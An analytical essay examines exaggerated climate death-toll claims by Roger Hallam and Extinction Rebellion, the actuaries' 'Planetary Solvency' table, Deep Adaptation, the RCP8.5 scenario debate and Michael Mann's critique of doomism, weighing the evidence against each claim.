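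Three days after the interview, Spratt (2019) defended Hallam in *At 4°C of warming, would a billion people survive?* by collecting similar remarks from other scientists. In 2009 Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, Rockström's predecessor at Potsdam, reportedly told a conference that the planet's carrying capacity at 4°C was below one billion. He later said he had been talking about six or eight degrees. Kevin Anderson, then director of the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change, said in the same year that with 4°C to 6°C of warming and a population of nine billion, "you might have half a billion people surviving". James Lovelock, who proposed the Gaia theory, had estimated in 2006 that a hot Earth could support about 500 million people. Spratt concluded that Hallam had not gone too far.

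Lights is not quite right to call the six billion "a figure made up by Roger", because eminent people had said things that pointed to it. But they had said them in talks and interviews, and none had published a calculation of deaths. Several were speaking of carrying capacity, the number of people the planet could support, and a population can shrink towards that number through fewer births as well as more deaths. All of them were describing warming of 4°C or more. Hallam left out that condition and presented their opinions as a prediction by science. Dropping a condition and adding false certainty were also two of the four changes that turned SR15 into a slogan. One billion survivors was at the upper end of these guesses, so he did not pick the most frightening number.

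The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked four researchers about the claim and rated it "Incorrect" in *Prediction by Extinction Rebellion's Roger Hallam* because no published research supports it. Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution for Science said he knew of no analysis in good journals that gave six billion deaths from starvation a substantial probability. He added that published estimates of economic damage this century ranged from a few per cent of global GDP to tens of per cent in the most extreme cases.

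Patrick Brown of San José State University explained that people misread crop studies because most of the worrying projections compare future yields with what farmers would have harvested without climate change, not with today's harvest. Technology has raised yields by 100–200% over the period of warming so far, despite any damage from the climate. Farmers can also respond to lower yields by planting more land. A 10% drop in yield on 10% more land leaves total production almost unchanged.

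Amber Kerr, an agricultural researcher at the University of California, Davis, was the only reviewer to give an upper limit. She found it hard to see how deaths could exceed tens of millions "or, at most, the low hundreds of millions", even if staple yields fell by 10–20% amid great inequality, political instability and fast population growth. She considered only food-related deaths, because war and disease were harder to anticipate and outside her expertise.

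Peter Kalmus, a data scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, dissented and called the claim "unrateable". He did not see how anyone could confidently rule out six billion deaths, especially since climate change might contribute to a nuclear war. Models had tended to underestimate the melting of ice sheets, and civilisational collapse is much harder to model than ice. He thought a listener could reasonably take "six billion" as a figure of speech for the worst case.

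Kalmus has a point about the limits of knowledge, and none of the other three showed that such a catastrophe is impossible. But he agreed with them that science does not predict it, and Hallam had claimed that it does. The statement "Scientists cannot rule out billions of deaths" would have passed the review. The figurative reading is also hard to reconcile with Hallam's insistence that he was only reporting a diagnosis.

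### Andrew Neil asks for the evidence

XR's leaders had reason to know that the number was a problem. On 6 September 2019, *Climate deaths, Austerity, Pet food* (2019), an episode of BBC Radio 4's statistics programme More or Less, examined its origins. Later that month Lights, then XR's media coordinator in the UK and a national spokesperson, told Kalaugher that it was "imperative that Extinction Rebellion gets the facts right". She called this a work in progress, since many members were not scientists. She also thought that XR had to combine the rigidity of science with a more fluid kind of communication to reach people without scientific training.

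On 9 October Andrew Neil, a BBC political interviewer with a reputation for checking sources, asked Lights for the evidence on live television. *Testing XR's claims* (2019), a University of Bath blog post written the following week by a viewer who thought Neil had won the argument, describes the exchange. Neil said that the IPCC had found no evidence that billions would die in the next few years, and that XR was scaring people and "making children cry". When he asked how Britain could reach zero carbon by 2025, Lights replied, "I'm not here to give you solutions", and suggested listening to experts. Asked how the country could replace its gas boilers in six years, she pointed out that people had reached the moon before they had the internet.

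The blogger noticed that Neil unnerved Lights by agreeing throughout that climate change was a serious problem. A sceptic would have been easier to answer, because campaigners prepare for opponents who deny the danger and can cite the IPCC against them. Neil cited the IPCC against XR, which left Lights no higher authority to appeal to. Her advice to listen to experts did not help either, because most of the experts Science Feedback had consulted had already rejected the figure.

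Lights has since written in her memoir that she could neither condemn Hallam on national television nor lie. In *Zion Lights climate activism has a cult problem*, an interview with the libertarian-leaning site Human Progress, she adds that XR's media trainers told her off for failing to defend the number and said XR had scientists who would back it. She answered that looking for scientists afterwards to support a rough calculation "is not how science works".

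This is the recollection of someone who had fallen out with the movement, and it contains at least one mistake. She places the interview a few weeks after XR activists disrupted the London Underground in October 2019, but the programme aired too early for that, on 9 October. Her remarks to Kalaugher do show, however, that she was already uneasy about accuracy at the time. Two days after the interview, hundreds of XR activists went to the BBC's headquarters to demand that broadcasters tell the truth about the climate emergency.

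XR began to distance itself from Hallam in November 2019 and announced in July 2020 that he no longer held a formal role in the UK organisation. Lights left XR in June 2020 and became UK director of Environmental Progress, a pro-nuclear group founded by Michael Shellenberger, who had just published a book against environmental alarmism. Newspapers began to publish her criticisms of XR, and the claim of six billion deaths came up repeatedly.

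XR answered in September with its *Statement on Zion Lights, Michael Shellenberger and the Breakthrough Institute* (2020). Most of it attacks the critics. It accuses Lights of a deliberate campaign to discredit XR, says she exaggerated her role there, and lists her and Shellenberger alongside "associated deniers and delayers". It originally put the environmental writer Mark Lynas in that category too, but XR later removed the line.

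The passage on the six billion deaths is more careful. XR conceded that people had "understandably questioned" the figure. It named the Rockström interview as the source, reported the correction in full, and argued that even the corrected remark cast doubt on whether half of today's population could survive 4°C of warming. XR called the prospect horrifying whether the loss of life was "in the order of one billion or six billion". It added that nobody can model precisely how human societies would respond to climate breakdown, but that several shocks at once might make whole systems fail together.

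Neil had asked where the number came from. Few people would disagree that one billion deaths would be horrifying, but that does not answer his question. If nobody can model how societies would respond, then six billion deaths, or any other total, cannot be a scientific prediction. XR had in effect replaced Hallam's prediction with a warning about a risk that scientists cannot quantify, without telling its readers that it had changed the claim. The warning is much easier to defend and is close to what Kalmus had said a year earlier.

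### One billion deaths at two degrees

Hallam later helped found Just Stop Oil, a group that blocked roads and attacked the glass of famous paintings. In 2023 Nick Robinson interviewed him for the BBC podcast Political Thinking, and Hallam published the transcript in *The British Establishment is A Cult*. This time he cited a source, reading out a sentence from a peer-reviewed paper in the journal Energies, according to which warming of 2°C or more would mean that mainly richer people had killed roughly a billion mainly poorer ones.

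The sentence is conditional, and Hallam read the condition aloud, but he then called the experience "effectively locked in". Later he said that billions would die if elites went on adding carbon to the air, "maybe six billion, maybe three billion", but that this was "an obscene discussion" he did not want to have. Spratt had also used the word "obscene" in 2019, about arguing over an exact body count. Yet Hallam's case for lawbreaking depended on the count, so other people had to be able to check it. He told Robinson that a billion deaths was "20 World War IIs" and that this settled whether disruption was justified.

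Robinson did not check it. He said that the debate among scientists was for another time, and spent the rest of the interview on tactics. Lynas thought this was a serious failure, because Hallam's conclusions followed fairly well from his premise. Lynas admired Hallam, had helped with legal support for activists and had given evidence in court on their behalf. He looked up the paper, by the engineer Joshua Pearce and the musicologist Richard Parncutt, and found that the figure of a billion came from an earlier article by Parncutt in a psychology journal.

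Parncutt calculates a best case and a worst case for 2°C of warming. In the best case, he starts from about 10 million deaths a year connected with poverty and supposes that climate change raises the number by 30%, which adds 3 million deaths a year, or 300 million over a century. For the worst case, he lists a longer series of impacts, such as the loss of glaciers and of biodiversity, and supposes that any one of them might kill 10 million people a year for a century, or a billion in all. He reasons that if several did, a total of three billion "may be realistic". He then takes the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the product of the two figures. In billions, this is √(0.3 × 3) ≈ 0.95, or about one billion deaths.

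Lynas found no evidence for the 30% or for the 10 million, and a midpoint calculated from two guesses is also a guess. Parncutt had openly called his numbers order-of-magnitude estimates and said that even their uncertainty was uncertain. The sentence that Hallam read out, from the paper's abstract, doesn't include those warnings. By September 2023, news outlets had reported the paper in 18 languages, according to a list in the University of Graz's *Media echo* (2023).

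Lynas also criticised the paper because its authors worked in other fields and cited themselves, but he admitted that these points were about the people and not the argument. His objections about the implications of the number are more interesting. He wrote that if a billion deaths were as certain as physics, he would think it right to injure and kill to prevent them, and he asked why Hallam would then stop at civil disobedience. He also asked how many activists would take Hallam's word for the figure, and how many might risk arrest expecting to use the paper in their defence.

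Hallam told Robinson that he was not primarily motivated by what works, and that XR had succeeded because its founders "were not interested in being successful – they were interested in telling the truth". He therefore can't defend exaggeration by saying that it works, as some campaigners do. By his own standard, his figures have to be true or at least well supported.

### The actuaries' table

Hallam's next source looked much stronger because it came from the insurance world. In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate financial risk, published *Planetary Solvency* with climate scientists at the University of Exeter. The report argued that governments should manage climate risk as insurers manage the risk of insolvency. An appendix contains a table for rating the severity of outcomes. Its columns for the economy, mortality and climate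 are shortened below.

| Rating | Loss of GDP | Deaths | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | More than 4 billion | 3°C or more |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | More than 2 billion | 2°C or more |
| Decimation | 10% or more | More than 800 million | Limited to 2°C |
| Severe | 5% or more | More than 400 million | Limited to 1.5°C after overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | More than 80 million | Below 1.5°C, limited overshoot |

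The top row can easily be read as a claim that more than four billion people die at 3°C, and the Guardian read it that way when it covered the report. Hallam then told audiences that an analysis by the British insurance sector showed that four billion people could die at 3°C and two billion at 2°C, and that this was "the minimum". He co-founded a campaign called 4 Billion Dead. *Fact-Check*, which the climate scientist David Armstrong McKay wrote for climatetippingpoints.info in August 2026, reports that the geophysicist Bill McGuire and the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt also repeated the figures. Hallam has also said that the court treated four billion deaths at 3°C as an agreed fact in a trial of Just Stop Oil activists that ended in acquittal.

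The table does not contain that finding. The report labels it "illustrative" and describes it as a method of ranking impacts, "not a prediction or central scenario". The body of the report does not plot mortality, because researchers had done so little work on large-scale loss of life from these risks. As an example of the ratings diverging, the report says that with about 1.3°C of warming the world was already at "severe" for climate but still at "limited" for the economy and for deaths.

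The figures in the column appear to be round percentages of a world population of eight billion. Four billion, two billion, 800 million, 400 million and 80 million are 50%, 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% of that total, and the same five percentages appear under GDP. Losing half of humanity to an asteroid would also rate as "extreme" on this scale.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries has added a clarification to its *Planetary Solvency* web page, telling people to read each column of the table separately, from top to bottom. It compares the table to a hospital triage scale, on which a very high fever and a failing organ may both count as critical although one need not cause the other. Armstrong McKay spoke to one of the report's authors and reported a slightly different account, in which the death figure illustrates a hypothetical worst case that later studies would replace with real estimates. On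 either account, nobody had calculated that four billion people would die.

Spratt, who had defended the figure of six billion deaths in 2019, reached the same view. In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, Spratt (2026) calculated the annual deaths that such claims imply, which the campaign had not done. At the current rate, warming might reach 3°C in about 50 years, so four billion deaths by then would mean an average of 80 million a year. Two billion deaths by the time warming reaches 2°C, which he expects around 2040, would mean some 130 million a year starting now. He found this "simply not credible".

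Spratt also tried to trace the figure. A colleague in Britain heard that it came from a scientific paper, Climate Endgame, but its lead author, Luke Kemp, denied that and said the paper contained no mortality forecasts. Spratt told people at the 4 Billion Dead project what he had found and urged more nuance, "but the die had been cast".

Spratt still thinks billions of deaths are a reasonable worst case at 3°C, especially if one counts the centuries of sea-level rise that would follow. The actuaries deserve some of the blame, because they put a temperature and a death toll side by side under one heading, in a report meant to alarm policymakers, and relied on a caption to keep readers from connecting them. Hallam's campaign is harder to excuse, since its members had heard the explanation from an ally by the summer of 2026. In *Good News*, Hallam uses the line "Billions will die as civilisation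 collapses" to promote a paper he wrote with the campaign team.

### How many deaths?

Lynas contrasted Hallam's billion with a World Health Organization (WHO) projection of 250,000 deaths a year from climate change between 2030 and 2050, about five million in total. Hallam's original six billion is 1,200 times that total, partly because it covers a longer period. Spread evenly over the roughly 80 years from 2019 to the end of the century, six billion deaths would be 75 million a year, still 300 times the WHO's rate.

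The smaller number is incomplete. UnHerd reports that it covers deaths from heat among the elderly, diarrhoea, malaria and childhood malnutrition, and that the WHO accepts it may be too low. It excludes deaths from war, displacement and the collapse of a government. EPIC's *Just how many people will die from climate change*, an extract from a New York Times column on the dispute between Hallam and Lynas, mentions two higher estimates from researchers who count differently. The biologist Colin Carlson calculated that warming had already killed four million people since 2000, through malnutrition, floods, diarrhoea, malaria and cardiovascular disease. Research by the Climate Impact Lab implies about 40 million additional deaths by the end of the century if warming reaches about 2°C.

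The WHO figure is therefore a partial estimate, and Hallam's figure was not an estimate at all. A complete estimate would have to include how people respond to warming. Spratt gives the example of the Gulf states, where oil money pays for air conditioning, desalinated water and imported food in heat that is becoming unlivable. The same temperatures would kill far more people in a poor country. Whether states cooperate over food or close their borders and fight could matter more than another half a degree of warming, and no climate model can forecast which they will do. This is a reason to distrust both a precise figure of six billion deaths and any claim that five million is the upper limit.

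The New York Times columnist asked how big the number would have to be to seem really big. Lynas had similarly asked whether 50 million or 500 million deaths would justify emergency action if five million did not. He could find no threshold at which the moral case changes, so an unverifiable claim of a billion deaths added nothing to that case and gave opponents something to refute.

### What Extinction Rebellion achieved

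In April 2019 XR occupied four sites in central London, including Waterloo Bridge, for up to two weeks, and the police made more than a thousand arrests. Michael Gove, then environment secretary, met some XR representatives. On 1 May Parliament declared a climate emergency, and in June the government made net zero emissions by 2050 a legal target. Lynas credits the protests with helping to deliver the net zero commitment. When Robinson interviewed Hallam, he suggested a link between the protests and the declaration, but added that the government would no doubt deny a direct link.

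Hallam told Sackur that before April the British public had no opinion on the climate emergency and that afterwards 67% agreed there was one. He did not name the poll. A single figure from after the protests also cannot show that opinion changed. People who had never heard the phrase "climate emergency" may still have been worried about the climate.

The order of events is also weak evidence, as it is for the "twelve years" slogan. Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, before XR's first demonstration. In October, about two weeks before that demonstration, ministers asked their official climate advisers about a net zero date, so they were considering the law before XR had done anything in public. The protests may have made the law easier to pass or brought it forward. The law set a date 25 years later than XR demanded, and Hallam regarded Parliament's response as an utter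 failure.

Hallam made the six billion claim in August 2019, after both the declaration and the law, so it cannot have contributed to either. XR was already talking in general terms about extinction and dying children by then, and this may have drawn people onto the streets. Lights, however, remembers the April protests as a cheerful family occasion where passers-by asked how they could help.

XR's later loss of support is just as hard to attribute to the claim. Lights says that the action on the Underground in October 2019, when commuters dragged an activist off the roof of a train, lost XR public goodwill and a lot of money. The hostile comment that Carbon Brief collected that month in *Climate protesters take to streets of cities worldwide* was mostly about disruption and "left-wing rabble tactics".

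There is better evidence of how exaggeration affected scientists, a group XR wanted to attract. Scott Archer-Nicholls, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Cambridge, told Kalaugher that he went to watch the April protests and found good organisation, sincere people and "a lot of alarmist misinformation". He had already seen signs of the misinformation in news reports, which had partly put him off joining sooner. He joined anyway because he thought XR had done more to shift the debate in two weeks than he had seen official discussions do in his ten years as a researcher. He also thought it would keep growing with or without scientists, so he preferred to correct its mistakes from inside.

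He thought most of the inaccuracies were minor compared with a legitimate call for action, but that they could do real damage to XR's credibility, and he noted that they contradicted its first demand. Caldeira, who had reviewed the six billion claim for Science Feedback, was sympathetic to XR's broad goals and found its members' public spirit inspiring. But he objected even to its name, because he thought climate change does not threaten human extinction, and he did not want people to do the right thing because they believed something false. Anderson, by contrast, thought XR's language was closer to the science and to the Paris Agreement than the public statements of many academics, who were far more pessimistic in private.

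These are the views of a few people who agreed to speak to a journalist, and nobody has counted the scientists who stayed away. Archer-Nicholls helped review new research for XR and advised on the climate science on its website. He said in September 2019 that its spokespeople had accepted his corrections. A year later, XR defended the six billion figure in a statement that also referred critics to a long document by its own group of scientists.

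## Climate scientists against doomism, and their critics

The scientists who reviewed Hallam's figure of six billion deaths were checking its accuracy. Michael Mann, the climatologist behind the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures, has made a broader objection since 2017. He argues that writers who make climate catastrophe look unstoppable do harm because their readers give up. This objection is about psychology and politics, and it could apply even to a writer who gets every fact right. Mann and his allies have usually combined it with complaints about factual errors, and their opponents have often answered only one of the two criticisms.

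### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

In July 2017 New York magazine published "The Uninhabitable Earth" by David Wallace-Wells, who wrote the magazine's "climate genocide" piece about SR15 a year later. He described the worst that climate change might do, including famine, economic collapse, plague and lethal heat. He had interviewed Mann but did not quote him, and Mann responded to the article within days.

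In *Fear Won't Save Us*, Mann (2017) said the article exaggerated the near-term threat from frozen methane, a greenhouse gas that thawing ground and seabed could release. He also rejected the claim that satellite data showed the globe warming since 1998 "more than twice as fast as scientists had thought". One satellite record had shown less warming than the others, and the scientists who maintained it had corrected it. His other objection was to the "doomist framing", which he thought presented the problem as unsolvable and fed a "paralyzing narrative". He gave no evidence that it paralysed anyone. On 12 July, Mann, Hassol and Toles (2017) took this argument further in a Washington Post op-ed, under a headline that called doomsday scenarios as harmful as climate change denial.

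About a dozen other scientists commented in Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on "The Uninhabitable Earth" gets wrong* (2017). Most thought much of the detail was sound but the overall impression was exaggerated. Daniel Swain of the University of California called the title hyperbolic, because no plausible scenario makes the whole Earth uninhabitable, and said the article gave readers no idea how likely its scenarios were. Alexis Berg of Harvard sympathised with the attempt to draw attention to bad outcomes, but found the article misleading because it did not openly state this aim or discuss how probable the outcomes were. Berg also thought some of its claims were factually wrong and others unsupported by research. David Archer of the University of Chicago found some inaccurate statements but thought the article's overall thrust was not wrong.

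Carl Mears, who works on the satellite record in question, said that the disputed sentence was true of his data but misleading. The correction multiplied the warming trend by about 2.6 when measured from January 1998, an exceptionally warm moment, and by about 1.6 when measured from a year later. So Wallace-Wells had chosen the most dramatic starting point, and Mann's reply, "That's just not true", was too strong.

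Mann also simplified the article's main claim, summarising it as saying that climate change would make the Earth uninhabitable by the end of the century. In the opening, which Reason (2017) quotes, Wallace-Wells wrote that "parts of the Earth will likely become close to uninhabitable" by then unless billions of people change how they live. That sentence contains a condition, a probability and a limit on the area affected, all of which the title omits. Wallace-Wells then weakened his own qualifications. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Alarmism Will Not Help Us in the Fight Against Climate Change*, he called it unlikely that all of his scenarios would be fully realised, but added that they were the baseline and "our schedule". The later dispute over emissions scenarios centred on the same error of treating a worst case as the baseline.

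Within a week the magazine had published an annotated version with its sources and several corrections. According to The Outline, Wallace-Wells apologised for the factual errors but not for the tone: "I think alarmism is called for because I am alarmed". In an essay reposted by MR Online, a defender suspected that the critics' real complaint was that the framing was not "useful".

That was true of some critics, though they disagreed about what the harm would be. Mann feared that readers would believe the article and despair. Pierre Friedlingstein of the University of Exeter thought the article was too easy to refute, and feared that opponents would do so and then persuade people that the whole problem was exaggerated. Only the second harm depends on the article containing mistakes.

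### Deep Adaptation

Wallace-Wells thought that people could still prevent the worst, but Jem Bendell did not. In *Deep Adaptation* he reviewed the climate science as of 2018 and concluded that climate change would inevitably cause social collapse, with catastrophe "probable" and human extinction "possible". On his blog he wrote that he expected collapse in many, perhaps most, countries within ten years. He told readers that they themselves would have no water in their taps, depend on neighbours for food and fear violent death. He therefore urged people to prepare by working out what to keep, what to give up and which older ways of living to revive, which he called resilience, relinquishment and restoration.

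Only the claim about collapse is categorical, and Bendell's critics attacked that claim. According to McIntosh, the paper had failed peer review for lack of scholarly rigour before Bendell posted it online. The paper relied partly on Arctic News, a blog that invoked a "methane bomb" and projected a possible temperature rise of 10°C by 2026. On the danger of extinction from methane, Bendell also cited Guy McPherson, who himself cited Arctic News.

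When Bendell asked for specific criticisms, Gavin Schmidt of NASA called the paper's account of Arctic methane "totally misleading" and its claims about runaway warming "nonsense". His colleague Christopher Colose had already argued against the idea of a sudden methane release in Science Feedback's review of Wallace-Wells. Arctic summers were hotter than today's in the middle of the present warm period and in the one before the last ice age, and there is no sign of a sudden release in either. Methane also turns into CO2 fairly quickly, and the air already contains about 200 times as much CO2 as methane. Colose expected a slow leak that would add slightly to the warming people cause directly.

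The best-known rebuttal came from inside the climate movement. Galen Hall joined Extinction Rebellion while studying at Oxford and became friends there with Thomas Nicholas, a physics doctoral student. Bendell's paper affected both of them deeply, according to a newspaper report that appears in thinc.blog's *Choose Your Spirit Rock in the Workshop of Doom* (2020). Bendell told the reporter to ignore "establishment figures in climatology" and "just actually go and look at the stuff yourself", as Hall and Nicholas had done.

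In July 2020, Nicholas, Hall and Colleen Schmidt published *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. In its opening lines, they called it false that runaway climate change had made collapse inevitable, and said the claim undermined the climate movement. In a version for The Ecologist, they accused Bendell of relying on pseudoscience and objected on moral grounds that his paper, about a problem rooted in inequality, never used the word "justice".

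In the openDemocracy version, they conceded that some form of societal collapse was plausible unless governments took enormous measures, and that the crisis was bad enough to justify mass nonviolent disruption. They disagreed with Bendell mainly because he thought collapse would follow whatever governments did.

Neither position can rest on climate physics alone. Even a large release of methane would not show that most countries would collapse within ten years, because collapse also depends on harvests, trade and politics. For the same reason, a mistaken claim about methane does not show that modern societies are robust.

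In *The worst argument to try to win*, Bendell (2020) answered Gavin Schmidt and another climate scientist, Wolfgang Knorr, and offered two minor corrections and two clarifications, none of which he thought affected his main points. He also annotated the July essay line by line. He called "doomism" an "undefined pejorative label" and argued that the end of industrial consumer society would not be doom for the hundreds of millions who suffer under it. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, he said the essay had attacked a straw man. He pointed out that Nicholas had signed a newspaper letter with an affiliation to the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and suggested that the nuclear industry had an interest in marginalising alarming readings of the science.

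An author's employer is not evidence about whether the Arctic is about to release its methane. Bendell's complaint about the label is stronger, because he did not tell people to do nothing. But his programme assumed that prevention had failed, which is what his critics disputed.

*Deep Adaptation & its critics* (2020), by a scholar of religion, argues that Deep Adaptation is a spiritual movement and that both sides, in arguing about evidence, overlook the impulse that draws people to it. That may explain why the corrections changed few minds among Bendell's followers. It does not excuse the errors, since Bendell had presented collapse as a conclusion from the science.

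### The scenario called RCP8.5

Some of the most frightening projections of the 2010s came from peer-reviewed studies, many of which used RCP8.5, the highest of four emissions pathways that researchers had prepared for climate modellers by 2011. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the planet would be absorbing by 2100. The IPCC's 2013 assessment gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming under this scenario for the last two decades of the century.

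To reach that level, the scenario's developers assumed a world with no climate policy, high population growth, slow income growth and only modest gains in energy efficiency. In the scenario, CO2 emissions triple and coal use rises fivefold by 2100. Late in the century, when oil runs short, people make vehicle fuel from coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this.

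The developers had picked RCP8.5 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this does not imply a 10% chance of something worse. Nobody had designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so counting them does not produce a probability.

Many researchers nevertheless described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing more. In a 2020 commentary in Nature, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked them to stop. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. Presenting RCP8.5 as the default made the most extreme version of inaction look like the expected one. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster later blamed this misuse partly on poor communication between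 the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

Mann was among those who objected, although he is known for criticizing alarmists. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), he pointed out that the commentary was an opinion piece and that its projections left out carbon cycle feedbacks, in which warming releases more greenhouse gas. That season's Australian bushfires, for example, had released about twice as much carbon as the country's fossil fuels did in a year. He cited an earlier study that gave current policies as much as a 17% chance of exceeding 4.1°C of warming, and concluded that it was very difficult to rule out more than 4°C. He also complained that the commentary had led to distorted headlines, so he was worried about the effects of reassuring messages as well as frightening ones.

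Schwalm and colleagues (2020) defended RCP8.5 on different grounds in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that the scenario matched total historical emissions to within 1% and argued that it was also the best match for stated policies up to mid-century. The historical match is weak evidence, because most of those emissions came before the scenarios diverged. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that actual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, a middle scenario.

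The modelling community has now dropped the old high-end emissions level. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe the scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC assessment in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. They judge the old level "implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

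| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming in 2100 (median) | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES A1FI | Third and fourth | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.1°C |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth | 4.9°C | 3.7–6.5°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth | 4.6°C | 3.5–6.2°C |
| High | Seventh (in preparation) | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |

The new "high" scenario assumes that governments roll back existing policies. A "medium" scenario, which freezes policies as they stood in 2025, reaches 2.9°C, close to what Hausfather and Peters proposed in 2020.

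Only part of the drop comes from progress. Hausfather and colleagues put the gap between RCP8.5 and the medium scenario at about 1.7°C. Policy and technology account for roughly 0.7°C of that, since the average no-policy scenario led to about 3.5°C and their estimate for the medium scenario was 2.8°C, and the other 1°C was never likely to happen. Scientists involved in the new scenarios differ about how to describe this. Detlef van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 had never been a likely outcome, while his co-author Chris Smith stressed that it had been plausible in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible.

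Very high warming remains possible even with lower emissions. Under the medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues found about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100, and Hausfather's later analysis gives a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement, attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave out any damage climate change might do to the economies they describe. Hausfather and Peters were therefore right that nobody should have treated 4°C as the default, although nobody could rule it out, as Mann said.

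Wallace-Wells had relied on the RCP8.5 scenario too. In *The climate 'crisis' isn't what it used to be*, Curry (2022) quotes him as accepting, after his 2019 book came out, that anyone who had based their idea of likely warming on RCP8.5, "including me", should probably revise that idea. He told WBUR (2022), "I wouldn't say an uninhabitable earth", and described the future as "post safe, and yet sub-apocalyptic".

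Friedlingstein's fear about ammunition for opponents came true in May 2026, when President Trump announced on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". As McSweeney and colleagues explain, the IPCC had not produced the scenario and had admitted nothing. However, a White House order of May 2025 had made the narrower and accurate point that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. Years of loose usage had given the administration one true criticism alongside its false ones. It is unclear whether that criticism persuaded anyone, since Trump and the newspapers that repeated his claim had long been hostile to climate policy.

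### Does doomism help polluters?

By then Mann had developed his 2017 complaint into a theory about who benefits from doomism. At Harvard in April 2024, he said that "bad actors" were fanning doomism because it takes the people most likely to campaign and "pushes them to the sidelines" (Harvard Gazette, *Forget 'doomers.' Warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says*). In their 2025 book *Science Under Siege*, Mann and Hotez argue that doomers also help polluters by attacking mainstream climate scientists, which divides the movement, and that bots and trolls have carefully nurtured this quarrel.

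This theory contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that messages of hopelessness make people less active, which researchers can test by experiment, as the next section describes. The second is that these messages have led a significant number of campaigners to stop campaigning. The third is that fossil fuel interests deliberately spread these messages.

Mann and Hotez cite hostile tweets as evidence of the quarrel. Eliot Jacobson, a self-described doomer with 75,000 followers, wrote that he loathed Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, and called them "hopium addicts". The tweets show that some doomers are rude to scientists, but not that anyone stopped campaigning or that a company or government was behind the accounts. Polluters may well benefit from despair even if they did nothing to cause it.

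Deep Adaptation offers some evidence against the second claim. Bendell contributed to Extinction Rebellion's handbook, and Extinction Rebellion (XR) gave his ideas a platform while police were arresting many of its members in London. Hall and Nicholas were active in XR and took the paper seriously enough to spend months checking it. Belief in near-certain collapse and willingness to be arrested evidently coexisted in one movement. These examples don't show how the paper affected people who never joined a protest, who are harder to find.

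Mann's use of the word has also widened. Another End of the World's *I Read Michael Mann's The New Climate War* (2021), a hostile review of his earlier book, says that he criticises McPherson, Bendell and Wallace-Wells there, among others, and that he applied the term "soft doomism" to all of Extinction Rebellion. By this account, the same chapter covers both McPherson, who saw no future for humanity, and a movement demanding net zero by 2025.

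In 2025 Mann and Hotez defined soft doomism as the view that cutting emissions alone cannot prevent catastrophic warming, and gave two respected scientists, Kevin Anderson and James Hansen, as examples. Hansen had written in late 2023 that the UN knew the 1.5°C and 2°C targets were dead and was therefore lying. Mann and Hotez replied that rapid emissions cuts could still avert "a catastrophic planetary warming of 1.5 degrees Celsius" and that Hansen was confusing pessimism about policy with physics.

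On 1.5°C, Hansen's forecast has held up better. UNEP now says that exceeding that level is unavoidable, and even its most ambitious pathway requires removing CO2 on a large scale to bring temperatures back down. Under the definition that Mann and Hotez used, with 1.5°C as the catastrophic level, UNEP's statement would count as soft doomism. Hansen was too pessimistic about 2°C, which the new "low" scenario still avoids, with warming of 1.8°C in 2100.

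In 2024 Mann said that the obstacles to staying below 1.5°C were "entirely political". This was defensible as a statement about what was physically possible, but a forecast has to include politics. Predicting that governments will miss a target does not imply that they are unable to meet it, let alone that they should stop trying.

### The IPCC chair, a president and Bill Gates

Similar warnings against despair have come from people with more authority or money than Mann. In July 2023, just after becoming IPCC chair, Jim Skea told *Der Spiegel* that the world would not end if it warmed by more than 1.5°C, although it would be more dangerous. He also said in an interview that constantly telling people they were doomed to extinction would paralyse them. The first remark restated SR15's graded risks. The second repeated Mann's claim about motivation, which is no better supported when the IPCC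 chair makes it.

That September President Biden told reporters in Hanoi that warming above 1.5°C was a more frightening threat than nuclear war. Mann has criticised Biden's language on 1.5°C, and it does treat a political target as a point beyond which disaster begins, the error that Allen and others had found in the "twelve years" slogan. But Mann and Hotez themselves described 1.5°C as catastrophic two years later, which makes Mann's criticism hard to sustain.

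Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and a large funder of clean energy and global health, published the memo *Three Tough Truths About Climate* in October 2025, shortly before that year's UN climate conference. He rejected a "doomsday view" in which climate change soon wrecks civilisation, and wrote that climate change would not lead to humanity's demise. His objection to doom differed from Mann's. He thought frightened people still acted but concentrated too much on near-term emissions targets, and that doom drew money away from health and farming in poor countries, where it would do more good.

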